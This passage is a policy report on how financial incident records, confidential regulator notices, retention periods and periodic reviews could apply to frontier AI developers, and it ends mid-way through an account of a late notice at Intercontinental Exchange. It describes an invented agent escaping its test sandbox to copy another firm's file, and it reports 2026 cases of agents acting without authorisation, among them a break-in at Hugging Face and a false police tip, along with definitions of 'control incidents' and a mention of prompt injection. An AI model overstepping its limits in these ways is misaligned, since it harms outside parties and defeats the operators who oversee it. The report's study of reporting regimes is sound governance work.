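# Incident records, confidential notices to regulators and periodic reviews: the rules in finance and their use for AI developers

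## What are these duties, and why are they proposed for AI developers?

Financial law requires banks, brokers and stock exchanges to keep certain records for a fixed number of years, tell their regulator in confidence when certain things go wrong, and review their systems and controls at set intervals. Some governments now impose parts of these requirements on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and researchers want the rules to go further. Statutes usually define these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue.

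*Regulation SCI* (eCFR, 2014), short for Systems Compliance and Integrity, is an American rule that contains all three duties. It covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies and some other operators of market systems, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it. The rule applies to "SCI events", which include disruptions of a trading system, intrusions into one, and cases where a system runs in a way that breaks securities law or the exchange's own rules. An exchange must notify the SEC of such events, keep all documents relevant to its compliance, and have objective and experienced staff review its systems at least once each calendar year.

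An incident record is a company's dated account of something that went wrong, with the evidence that supports it. The incident log is the running collection of these records, including those the company never reports to anyone. The retention period is the minimum time the law requires the company to keep a record.

Each of these duties achieves little without the others. A regulator that receives a notice has only the company's word for what happened, unless it can compare the notice with records from the time. In securities law, Rule 17a-1, reproduced by FindLaw, therefore requires exchanges and clearing agencies to promptly provide copies of the documents they must keep whenever an SEC representative asks. Reviewers also need records. Without last year's log, they can inspect the current controls but cannot learn how often those controls failed. Keeping a log, in turn, does little good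 if nobody outside the company ever hears of it and nobody inside rereads it.

### One incident, from machine log to review

An invented case shows the sequence of these duties. Its deadlines come from Regulation SCI, which does not apply to AI developers, and the regulator that receives the notices is also invented.

A developer is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools, on a programming exercise. The test machine should have no internet access, but at 02:14 on 2 March the agent finds a misconfigured server, reaches the internet through it and copies a file from another company's storage. The developer's computers automatically log the times, commands and network addresses in a few hundred lines, among millions of lines of routine activity. Nobody has read those lines, nothing in them marks the event as wrong, and the developer deletes such logs after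 30 days.

On 14 March an engineer checking network traffic notices the connection. She stops the deletion and tells the manager responsible for the test, and together they write the incident record. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, suggests that such a record should cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. In this case, these are the programming exercise, the ban on internet access, the saved log, the shutdown of the test and the copied file. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) would add the organisational background, such as who approved the test and which safeguards the company had documented, because the cause may lie in a management decision as easily as in the model.

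Under Regulation SCI, a firm must notify the regulator immediately once a responsible manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred, and must follow up in writing within 24 hours. The written notice must describe the event and the affected systems, but it need only estimate who was harmed, and how badly, to the extent the firm knows at that point. Under the same rules, the developer reports on 15 March that an agent left its test environment and reached one outside company. Late in March the engineers find that it also reached a second company, and the developer corrects its account. The investigation is still open 30 days after the event, so an interim report is due on 1 April. The investigation closes on 24 April, and the developer submits a final report within five business days, including an analysis of who may have lost what.

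*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) suggests that this staging may also suit severe AI incidents. An early report lets officials decide whether they need to act, while the company still has time to find out what happened.

The annual review begins in November. The reviewers compare the March notice with the saved log and test whether the server now blocks outside traffic. They also read the rest of the incident log and find an entry from 16 February, when a different agent tried the same server, the connection timed out, and an engineer recorded it as a glitch. The company reasonably did not report this to a regulator. But read with the March record, the entry shows that the hole had been open for at least two weeks and that the engineer had seen a sign of it. Under Regulation SCI, the company would have to send the reviewers' report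 to senior management within 30 days of the review's completion, and to the regulator and the board within a further 60 days.

### Four dates

Four dates matter in this case: when the incident occurred (2 March), when it was detected (14 March), when notice was given (15 March) and when the retention period ends, which is still years away. Companies and regulators can easily misunderstand each other if they do not say which date they mean.

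How soon a company detects an incident depends on how well it watches its systems, and how soon it then notifies the regulator depends on how fast it is willing or obliged to report. Most reporting deadlines cover only the time between detection and notice, so a company can meet a 24-hour deadline and still report something that happened months ago. One of the incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 involved a similar delay. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) puts detection in late September and notice to the police in early October, which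 means that nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

Regulation SCI's 30-day deadline for an interim report is poorly suited to such a case because it runs from the occurrence. That makes sense for an exchange, where a trading halt is hard to miss. For the Philadelphia tip, the deadline would have expired on 17 August, six weeks before detection.

Automatic monitoring alone will not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

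The date when retention ends is the easiest to forget. Rule 17a-1 (eCFR) requires exchanges and clearing agencies to keep their documents for at least five years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The same five-year period applies to the other firms under Regulation SCI, as LegalFix's *Recordkeeping requirements related to compliance with Regulation SCI* shows. But a five-year rule for incident records does not protect a raw machine log that the company deletes before it knows about the incident. In the invented case, the evidence would have been deleted after another 18 days. With a delay like the one in Philadelphia, a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked for it.

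### Control incidents and near misses

What belongs in the log depends on what counts as an incident. The most specific American definition comes from voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach limits its operator set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. (The official phrase is "SI control incident". An executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports; the plain word here is AI.)

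An agent directed by an attacker does not count as acting "without instruction," according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This can happen through prompt injection, where the attacker hides commands in text that the model reads. The agencies want to separate a system that someone hijacked from one that overstepped unprompted. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. Hoefer points out that a control incident need not hurt anyone outside the company.

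The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that this leaves a blind spot for the organisations that rogue agents reach. That seems right for logging. On the day of detection, a company will often not know whether an attacker was involved, so if it logged only control incidents, it would have to wait for the result of the investigation before opening a record. The definition works better as a label that investigators attach later.

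A near miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The February entry in the invented case is an example. Wei and Heim instead define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. A harmless escape from a test environment is therefore a near miss under their definition but a full control incident under the federal definitions. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement among laws and databases on whether harmless events count as incidents.

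The main argument for logging near misses and harmless incidents is that serious failures are rare, so a company that studies only those learns slowly. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. Nobody knows whether AI agents fail in similar proportions, but even at a much lower ratio, most of the evidence would be in events that no reporting law covers. Banking and aviation rules have long covered near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II banking framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management, and that international aviation rules require investigation of near misses without blame. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026)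 urges AI companies to do the same and to treat near misses as data on the health of the whole deployment. Sidhu and colleagues report that no such system is in wide use for AI.

Whether companies should also have to report near misses is more contested. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory regimes include them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that broad mandatory triggers would overwhelm officials with weak signals and could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. Regulation SCI takes a middle course for events with trivial or no impact. The exchange need not send an immediate notice, but it must record every such event and send the SEC a quarterly summary of those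 that are disruptions or intrusions. The Forum's objection is strong against requiring a 24-hour notice for every anomaly, but it is much weaker against a quarterly summary and does not apply to keeping the record.

### Confidential notice, public disclosure and voluntary sharing

News of an incident can leave a company by several routes, and the public debate often runs them together.

The law requires companies to send confidential notices to a regulator and shields those notices from public release, whereas public disclosures are available to everyone. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes another SEC rule, which requires a company with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Materiality there depends on what the incident means for the company's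 finances and operations, so a frightening event in a laboratory that costs shareholders nothing may never have to be disclosed under this rule.

Companies can also share information voluntarily, which means they break no law by withholding it. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which recipients may use only for safety and security. Members share with one another continuously, whereas a company sends a notice to a regulator after a particular event. Companies can also volunteer reports to government, and the October practices invite them to do so for control incidents and near misses.

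Notices are kept confidential to encourage firms to report frankly. A frank report lists what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and Hoefer observes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repetition. However, confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking how well the regulator used what it learned. A notice to a regulator also does not reach the people affected by the incident. Regulation SCI therefore separately requires an exchange to promptly inform members who may have been affected by an event, with exceptions for trivial events and for some sensitive details of intrusions. In the invented case, the two companies whose systems the agent entered would have good reason to want such a notice.

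### The case for the duties

AI developers know far more than governments about how their systems fail, because they hold the logs, run the tests and employ the people who can interpret both. The abstract of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an IAPS paper led by Noam Kolt, starts from this imbalance and argues that reports to government, industry and civil society would help policymakers design better-targeted rules. Public incident databases are a poor substitute because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they draw mainly on media reports and probably capture a small fraction of incidents. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has urged the government to make sure it learns of new kinds of AI harm through incident reporting and not from the news.

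Events in 2026 gave the argument some urgency. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or tests, according to TechRadar. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Merken and Scarcella found in September that no federal system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it.

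An AI system may respond differently to similar inputs, so investigators often cannot rerun an incident to see what happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes this difficulty, which came up at a federal workshop in May 2026. The problem strengthens the case for records in particular, because evidence the company did not save at the time may be impossible to recreate.

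*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that incident reporting limits further harm, exposes weak controls and guides repairs, but does not prevent hazards beforehand. Even these benefits require that someone competent receives the reports, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond.

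## What records must financial firms keep, for how long and in what form?

American securities law has its most detailed record-keeping rules for brokers and dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records these firms must make, such as a daily register of trades. It is needed because a retention rule alone would not require firms to create those records. Rule 17a-4 sets how long firms must keep the records and how they must store them. It also covers papers that a firm would produce anyway, including bank statements, contracts and messages.

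Rule 17a-4 dates from 1948, and the SEC has amended it many times since. The SEC (2025) counts about 3,298 active brokers and estimates that each spends an average of 254 hours a year preserving records under the rule. That is a little over six weeks of full-time work for one person, though the average covers both tiny firms and global banks.

### Six years, three years and the exceptions

The current text of eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires a broker to keep its core accounts for at least six years. These are the daily register of trades and cash movements, the ledgers of the firm's own assets and debts, the account of each customer, and the record of which securities the firm holds and for whom. The broker must also keep, for the same period, a list for each office of the people who can explain its records without delay, which helps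 examiners understand the files they obtain.

Firms must keep most other records for three years. These include order tickets (the note a broker makes of each customer's instruction), trade confirmations, customer complaints, bank statements, written agreements, internal auditors' working papers and the results of derivatives dealers' periodic reviews of their risk controls. The most contested item is every message the firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memos.

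For both classes, the period normally runs from the day the firm makes the record, but for some documents it starts later. A firm must keep the papers that set the terms of a customer's account until six years after the account closes, and a compliance manual until three years after the firm stops using it. An investigator can then compare what employees did with the instructions they had at the time, even if the firm has since rewritten the manual. A firm must keep its founding documents and board minutes for as long as it or any successor exists. A broker that leaves the business must keep its remaining records until their periods run out.

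One part of the rule comes close to requiring an incident record as this report uses the term. When a broker detects unauthorised access to customer information, it must keep its written account of the intrusion, the response and the recovery for three years. It must also keep a record of its investigation into whether the law required it to notify customers, and of the basis for its decision, even if it decides to notify nobody. In the previous section's invented case, the engineer who dismissed the February connection as a glitch left no reasons for a reviewer to examine.

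The shortest retention period in the rule is 18 months, which applies to the reports that brokers run to spot unusual activity in customer accounts. The firm does not have to store such a report if it can promptly reproduce it on request. If the firm has changed its computer system in the meantime, it must explain each change that affected the report. If the new system cannot reproduce the report in any format, the firm must hand over the settings it used to generate the report and say how often it ran. The SEC allows firms to recreate records instead of storing them, but only for routine reports that a computer generates from stored data.

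During the first two years of either main period, the firm must keep the records in "an easily accessible place". FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit body that supervises brokers under the SEC. Its *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) counts records in a branch office as easily accessible if the broker agrees to send them to its main office within 36 hours of a regulator's request. The same applies to foreign branches, provided that the foreign country's law does not hinder this.

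### How the storage rule works

In 1997 the SEC allowed brokers to keep records electronically if they used write-once storage, in which nobody can alter or erase a record during its retention period. The first systems used optical disks that could physically be written only once. Write-once storage remained the only electronic format brokers could use until 2022, when the SEC added an alternative based on an audit trail.

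A broker can now choose between write-once storage and an audit-trail system. Suppose a clerk enters a trade at $10.50 and later corrects the price to $10.05. In write-once storage, the first entry stays unchanged and the clerk adds a second. In an audit-trail system, the clerk may overwrite the price, but the system must log the change, its date and time and, where applicable, the identity of the person who made it. The trail must hold enough information to recreate the original record if anyone modifies or deletes it.

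The audit-trail option lets a firm keep records in the database its staff use every day instead of a separate archive. The reliability of the records then depends on the trail. An administrator who could edit both could change a record without leaving a trace, so the rule also requires the system to protect the security and authenticity of the records. Write-once storage requires less trust in the people who run the system, but a firm that uses it must still have an audit system that shows who is accountable for entering records.

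Whichever format the broker picks, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. It must have a backup or other redundancy in case the original becomes unavailable. It must also be able to export any record both in a form that a person can read and in an electronic format that an examiner can open without the firm's own software.

The broker must promptly give the SEC, on request, legible, true, complete and current copies of any record the rule requires it to keep. The standard is stricter for electronic records, which the firm must be ready to provide immediately at all times. The two-year "easily accessible" requirement therefore matters mainly for paper records, which a firm may move to a distant warehouse in the third year.

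Finally, in case a firm cannot or will not cooperate, each broker with an electronic system must file an undertaking, a signed promise that the regulators will get the records. Either a senior executive of the firm or an unaffiliated outsider may sign it. Before 2022, the signatory had to be an outsider. The signatory must be able to get the records independently or have a specialist who can, and promises to take reasonable steps to download any record that a regulator has asked for if the firm fails to do so. An executive who signs may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists but remains responsible.

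Companies that store records for brokers must also file undertakings. In the traditional version, the storage company agrees to let the SEC examine the records and to provide copies itself. A cloud provider can file a lighter version if the broker can reach its own files without the provider's help. The provider acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and promises to help, and not obstruct, the SEC and any trustee who liquidates the broker. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, asks the SEC to abolish these undertakings in its letter *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025). It argues that they deter firms from adopting secure modern technology and that some cloud providers refuse to sign them. That is a real drawback, but without some such promise, the SEC would depend on the goodwill of a company it does not regulate when a broker fails.

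These safeguards protect a record once it enters the system. They cannot show whether the clerk told the truth or preserve a message that never reached the system.

### One trade, followed to the end of its retention periods

Suppose a broker receives a customer's order on 10 March 2026 and carries it out the same day. The broker makes an order ticket, which it must keep for three years, and an entry in its daily register of trades, which it must keep for six. Under the rules, the timeline for each record would be as follows.

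| Dates | Order ticket | Entry in the register of trades |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 to 9 March 2028 | Keep in an easily accessible place | Keep in an easily accessible place |
| 10 March 2028 to 9 March 2029 | Keep; remote storage allowed | Keep; remote storage allowed |
| 10 March 2029 to 9 March 2032 | Firm may destroy it | Keep; remote storage allowed |
| From 10 March 2032 | Firm may destroy it | Firm may destroy it |

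The dates in the table are minimums, and nothing in the rule obliges the firm to destroy anything.

A legal hold overrides a firm's right to destroy records. It is an instruction to staff, given once the firm expects a lawsuit or an investigation, to stop deleting anything that may be relevant. Rule 17a-4 does not cover holds. The duty to preserve this material comes from the general law on evidence, under which courts can penalise a party that loses material it should have saved.

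Suppose that in January 2029 the SEC asks about the trade. The firm must then keep the ticket past 10 March 2029, along with any relevant notes, drafts or chat messages, even those no retention rule covers. If the investigation closes in November 2030 and the lawyers lift the hold, the firm may destroy the ticket immediately, but it must keep the register entry until March 2032.

If the SEC had first asked in April 2029, the firm might already have lawfully discarded the ticket. In that case, the register would still show that the trade took place and at what price, but not the customer's instructions or when the firm received them. A hold imposed then could not recover those details, because a hold preserves only records that still exist.

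### The crime of destroying records

A firm that deletes a record too early breaks a regulatory rule even if the deletion was an accident. Section 1519 of title 18 of the United States Code separately makes it a federal crime to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Congress passed the section in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron.

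The section can apply before an investigation begins, because it also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An executive who deletes a file because she expects questions next month can therefore be guilty. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a case about a fishing captain accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard, the Supreme Court limited the section's phrase "tangible object" to things that people use to record or preserve information. Computer logs and chat messages clearly qualify.

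Unlike the SEC rules, the section applies to everyone, including AI developers. But it creates no duty to make or keep records. A company that automatically deletes its machine logs after 30 days, without any investigation in mind, commits no crime under it. Prosecutors must also prove intent, which is difficult when the person who deleted the file can point to a routine schedule. A fixed retention period avoids that difficulty because the regulator only has to show that a required record is missing.

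### Periods for other financial firms

Retention periods differ among financial firms, and they also start at different moments.

| Firms | Main rule | Minimum period | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers in the United States | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Six years for core accounts, three for most other records | Usually the day the firm makes the record |
| Investment advisers in the United States | SEC Rule 204-2 | Five years for most records | The end of the fiscal year of the last entry |
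| Futures and swaps firms in the United States | Rule 1.31 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Five years for most records, one year for recorded calls | The day the firm makes the record or, for a swap, the day the swap ends |
| Investment firms in the EU | MiFID II | Five years for calls and messages about orders, up to seven if the regulator asks | The day the firm makes the record |

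The start of the retention period can matter as much as its length. An adviser whose fiscal year ends in December must keep a record dated 10 March 2026 until the end of 2031, nearly as long as the broker's six years. A firm that enters into a ten-year swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments over time, must keep the related records for about fifteen years, since a dispute over the terms may arise only near the end of the swap.

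MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to record calls and messages about client orders, including conversations that were meant to lead to a trade but did not. Its stated purposes are to protect investors, improve market surveillance and give firms and clients legal certainty. These purposes explain why firms must keep records, but not why they must keep them for five years. The text of Rule 17a-4 doesn't explain its periods of three and six years either.

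A practical benchmark for these periods is the five years that US federal agencies generally have from a violation to seek a civil penalty. The five-year retention periods roughly match this, as do those for exchanges under Regulation SCI and for suspicious activity reports, the secret reports of possible crime that financial firms file with the Treasury. Brokers must keep messages for only three years, so for another two years the SEC can still punish misconduct although the broker may already have deleted the messages that would prove it.

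SIFMA wants a single three-year period for brokers and advisers, arguing that the present difference complicates compliance for firms that are both. A uniform period would be simpler, but five years would be as simple as three, and it would close the gap for brokers instead of extending it to advisers.

### The cases over messages on personal phones

The largest dispute over these rules in recent years concerned "off-channel" messages, which employees send about the firm's business through apps or phones that the firm does not archive. Finance Magnates reports that the cases mainly involved WhatsApp and personal text messages, and that the SEC brought them under its former chair, Gary Gensler. The SEC (2026) reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, or about $24 million per action. Some actions named several affiliates of one bank, so 95 is not the number of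 firms.

In the largest round, in September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC a combined sum of more than $1.1 billion. The SEC found that between January 2018 and September 2021 their employees had routinely discussed business by text on personal devices, and that the firms had failed to preserve most of those messages. Supervisors and senior executives, whose job was to enforce the ban on such messages, had done the same. The firms admitted the facts. The SEC said the missing messages had probably deprived it of evidence in other investigations.

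Under new leadership, the SEC has disowned the campaign. In its 2026 account of the previous year's enforcement, it groups the messaging cases with 13 others about crypto firms and the definition of a dealer. It says these cases identified no direct harm to investors, produced no benefit for them, rested on a misreading of securities law and wasted the agency's resources.

Record-keeping rules protect investors indirectly, by letting someone find out later what happened. When messages are missing, nobody can tell whether they would have revealed fraud, so the lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none. But if the harm from a lost message is unknowable, it cannot be used to set the size of a penalty. Penalties of $24 million per action then have to be justified by deterrence, and the SEC has not shown that smaller sums would have failed to change how banks behave.

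The industry objects to the scope of the duty as well as to the fines. SIFMA argues that the SEC wrote the rules for formal written communications and deliberately left out spoken ones. Employees now type into their phones much of what they would once have said aloud, when no rule required a record. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* describes a further complaint, that the SEC applies strict liability, under which a firm is at fault for a missing message however hard it tried to prevent the loss. SIFMA proposes a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for firms that adopt and carry out reasonable policies.

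Such a safe harbour, for policies that firms actually carry out, would not have helped the broker Benjamin Edwards in a case brought by FINRA. The firm prohibited business texts but, according to Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching*, had no procedure for checking whether employees obeyed. It agreed to a censure and a $750,000 fine. In an arbitration over its recruitment of a competitor's staff, the firm also incurred sanctions for handing over only some of the text messages it had to produce. It lost the arbitration and was ordered to pay $18.2 million.

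SIFMA's proposal on scope would change more than its proposal on liability. According to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, a broker would have to keep written messages only if they were sent to customers or among registered staff, dealt in substance with its securities business, and involved at least one person who must register with the broker. Engineers and other technical staff usually do not need to register, so a chat among them about a failing trading system could fall outside the general duty to keep messages, though it may be the best evidence of what went wrong. MiFID II treats personal phones differently, requiring EU firms to take reasonable steps to prevent employees from using private devices for relevant conversations that the firm cannot record or copy.

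The SEC has begun to revise the rules. Its agenda of 7 July 2026 lists 38 possible rulemakings, including record-keeping reform for brokers and advisers, and marks most of them as deregulatory, according to Mondaq's *SEC Watch* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the words "business as such". Which messages a broker must keep depends on those words, but the only guidance in the rule's definitions is that they include trading in certain swaps (eCFR). A firm that is unsure which messages count as business must archive everything or risk a fine.

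The changes were still preliminary in early December 2026. On 30 November, the SEC told the White House that it could soon propose lighter record-keeping duties for investment advisers (Corso, 2026, *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*). Three days later, the White House cleared a separate proposal on brokers that handle digital assets (Keely, 2026, *SEC Broker Crypto Rule Proposal Clears White House Review*). Until the SEC adopts a new rule, brokers must keep business messages for three years. Because the SEC has five years to seek penalties, its future leaders could still bring cases over messages that firms lose today.

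## How do financial firms notify regulators of incidents in confidence?

Retention rules help a regulator that already knows which records to ask for. Firms also have a duty to notify the regulator, so that it learns when something has happened.

For more than two decades, American exchanges and clearing agencies (which settle trades) told the SEC about computer failures under a voluntary programme. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended making the programme compulsory because it believed some firms had not properly acted on the SEC staff's recommendations. The SEC proposed a binding rule in March 2013. A month later, a software bug delayed the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange by more than three hours. The SEC adopted the rule, Regulation SCI, in November 2014. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*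 (2014) records the arguments exchanges and others made about it.

### When the clock starts

The invented AI case in the first section followed Rule 1002, set out in eCFR's *Obligations related to SCI events*. The rule's "responsible SCI personnel" are the senior managers in charge of the affected system and anyone they designate. The time allowed for notifying the regulator starts when they have "a reasonable basis to conclude" that an event has occurred, so a junior engineer's suspicion is not enough.

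The SEC first proposed that the duty to notify begin when a responsible manager "becomes aware" of an event. Firms objected that nobody could say exactly when awareness begins, and that they would have to report problems before diagnosing them. One exchange wanted to wait until it had confirmed the event. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) suggested "a reasonable basis to conclude" that an event had occurred, and the SEC adopted the phrase. The NYSE also wanted the test to apply to the firm as a whole, so that staff could first pass the question up the normal chain of command. To avoid delay, the SEC applied it to the responsible managers instead, who have time for a first analysis but cannot wait for certainty.

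When the duty to notify regulators depends on what managers know, a firm has some reason to keep them uninformed. Rule 1001 therefore requires written procedures for quickly telling the responsible managers about potential events, but sets no time limit. A firm that leaves a warning unread for a week may break Rule 1001 even if it later meets the 24-hour deadline.

### From the first call to the final report

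Rule 1002 first requires the firm to begin limiting the harm to investors and the market and to commit enough resources to fix the problem as soon as reasonably practicable.

A firm covered by the SEC's Regulation SCI must notify the SEC of an incident immediately, and a phone call is enough. The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) counts 48 firms under the regulation and estimates that each reports about five events a year, with the first notice given orally for roughly three-quarters of them. An oral notice takes about an hour and a half of staff time and costs the firm $512.

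The written notice is due within 24 hours of the trigger and takes much more work. The SEC estimates 24 hours of labour, split among compliance managers, lawyers and analysts. The firm must describe the event and estimate who was affected. To the extent it knows, it must also set out the possible effect on the market, its response so far and when it expects to resolve the problem. The firm writes the notice on a "good faith, best efforts basis", so an honest early mistake should not count against it if corrected later.

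Firms submit the notice on the SEC's *Form SCI*, where they state when the event occurred and when a responsible manager had a reasonable basis to conclude that it had. The SEC can use these two times to calculate how long the event went on before the notification period began. The form does not require firms to state when anyone first saw a sign of trouble, so the SEC cannot tell from the form alone whether a firm failed to notice the problem or noticed it and was slow to tell a manager.

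The firm must send the SEC updates regularly, or as often as the SEC reasonably asks, until it has resolved the event and closed its investigation. Updates correct material errors and add new material information. eCFR's *Electronic filing and submission* allows firms to give both first notices and updates without using the form.

The final report must include the firm's detailed assessment of the event's effects, any of its rules that relate to the event, and a copy of any information it gave its members. The SEC estimates that each event takes 35 hours of work, including any interim report.

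### One intrusion through every deadline

Suppose an intruder enters an exchange's order-routing server late on Monday 4 May 2026. On Wednesday morning, an analyst notices a strange login and alerts the responsible manager. By 11:30 the manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that someone has broken in, but cannot yet estimate the effect on trading. The exchange must then meet these deadlines.

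| Date | What happens | What the exchange must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026, 22:00 | The intruder enters the server | Nothing yet, but the 30 days for an interim report start |
| 6 May, 09:10 | The analyst notices the login | Tell the responsible manager quickly |
| 6 May, 11:30 | The manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that an intrusion occurred | Start corrective action, notify the SEC immediately and promptly inform affected members |
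| 7 May, 11:30 | The 24 hours end | Have submitted the written notice |
| 12 May | Engineers find a second compromised server | Update the SEC and inform any further members affected |
| 3 June | The investigation is still open after 30 days | Submit an interim report |
| 9 June | The exchange has fixed the problem and closes the investigation | Start preparing the final report |
| 16 June | Five business days have passed | Have submitted the final report |
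| 16 June 2028 | The final report is two years old | Keep it, though no longer necessarily in easy reach |
| 16 June 2031 | The final report is five years old | Keep it no longer, unless another duty applies |

The last two rows follow from Rule 1005, which covers all documents relating to compliance with the regulation, including correspondence and memoranda. This breadth matters because the SEC accepts spoken notices, and a note of the call may be the best evidence if the exchange and the SEC later disagree about what the manager said on 6 May.

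Under Rule 1005, before closing or giving up its registration, a firm must ensure that the SEC can still access its records for the rest of their retention period. As with brokers, an outside company that keeps the records must sign an undertaking, according to eCFR. Unlike the broker rule, Rule 1005 does not prescribe write-once storage or an audit trail.

If the manager had been able to estimate on 6 May that the intrusion would have no more than a trivial effect, the exchange would only have had to record it and include it in the quarterly report due by 30 July.

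The SEC estimates that each quarterly report still takes a firm 40 hours, or 160 hours a year. That is about a third of the roughly 470 hours a firm spends each year on all its reporting to the SEC under Rule 1002. Similar summaries of minor incidents would probably take AI developers considerable time too.

The SEC collects these summaries so that it can compare firms and find recurring problems. During the drafting, many firms objected that the proposed rule would lead to over-reporting, and one exchange wanted to report disruptions only once a year, even those with a real impact. A supporter of the rule replied that small events that look immaterial individually might form patterns worth attention.

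### Who can read the notices

Form SCI comes with a printed request for confidential treatment, so a firm does not have to draft one while dealing with an incident. The SEC promises to keep the information confidential "to the extent permitted by law". The main limit is the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. The act exempts records related to the supervision of financial institutions, and Congress has specified that firms the SEC regulates under the main securities trading statute count as financial institutions. AI developers generally do not, so their notices would need another exemption, such as the one for confidential commercial information, or a new one.

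Confidentiality restricts who can read a notice, but not how the regulator can use it. Regulation SCI contains no use restriction that would bar the SEC from using a notice against the firm that sent it, so a notice can become evidence in an SEC enforcement case.

The notices that exchanges must send to affected members are not confidential. After a disruption or a compliance failure, the exchange names the system and gives a summary, followed by details when it knows them. For an intrusion, it sends only a summary and an account of the repair. It may withhold this notice if sending it would probably compromise its security or the investigation, but it must document its reasons. The exchange must inform all its members if an event has any impact on a critical system, such as one that controls trading halts, or a significant impact on operations or market participants.

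If a large exchange notifies all its members of an incident, the notice is unlikely to stay secret. For the most serious events, confidentiality therefore protects the causes, the losses and the details of the investigation more than the fact that an incident occurred.

### Four days at Intercontinental Exchange

Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) owns the New York Stock Exchange and several other exchanges and clearing agencies. In 2024 it paid $10 million over a late notice about an intrusion that its subsidiaries had classified as trivial. The SEC's *In the Matter of Intercontinental Exchange Inc* (2024) sets out the facts, which ICE neither admitted nor denied.

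On Thursday 15 April 2021, another company warned ICE that hackers might have compromised one of the devices ICE employees used to log in remotely. The hackers were exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and ICE was one of several potential victims. ICE's security team gave the matter the lowest of five severity ratings. On Friday afternoon, the team found malicious code on one device and raised the rating to medium. By that evening, it had taken the device offline and hired an outside security firm.

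The SEC's deadlines started on Friday because the security staff whom most of the subsidiaries had designated as responsible had a reasonable basis that day to conclude that an intrusion had occurred. But the subsidiaries' legal and compliance staff, who had to notify the SEC, heard nothing until Tuesday 20 April. By then the security team had found that the hackers had taken the device's configuration data and some information about users, but had found no evidence that they had got further into the network. The subsidiaries met with the security team, judged the impact trivial and logged the event for their next quarterly reports. On Thursday 22 April, SEC staff contacted ICE because they were looking into reports of similar weaknesses elsewhere.

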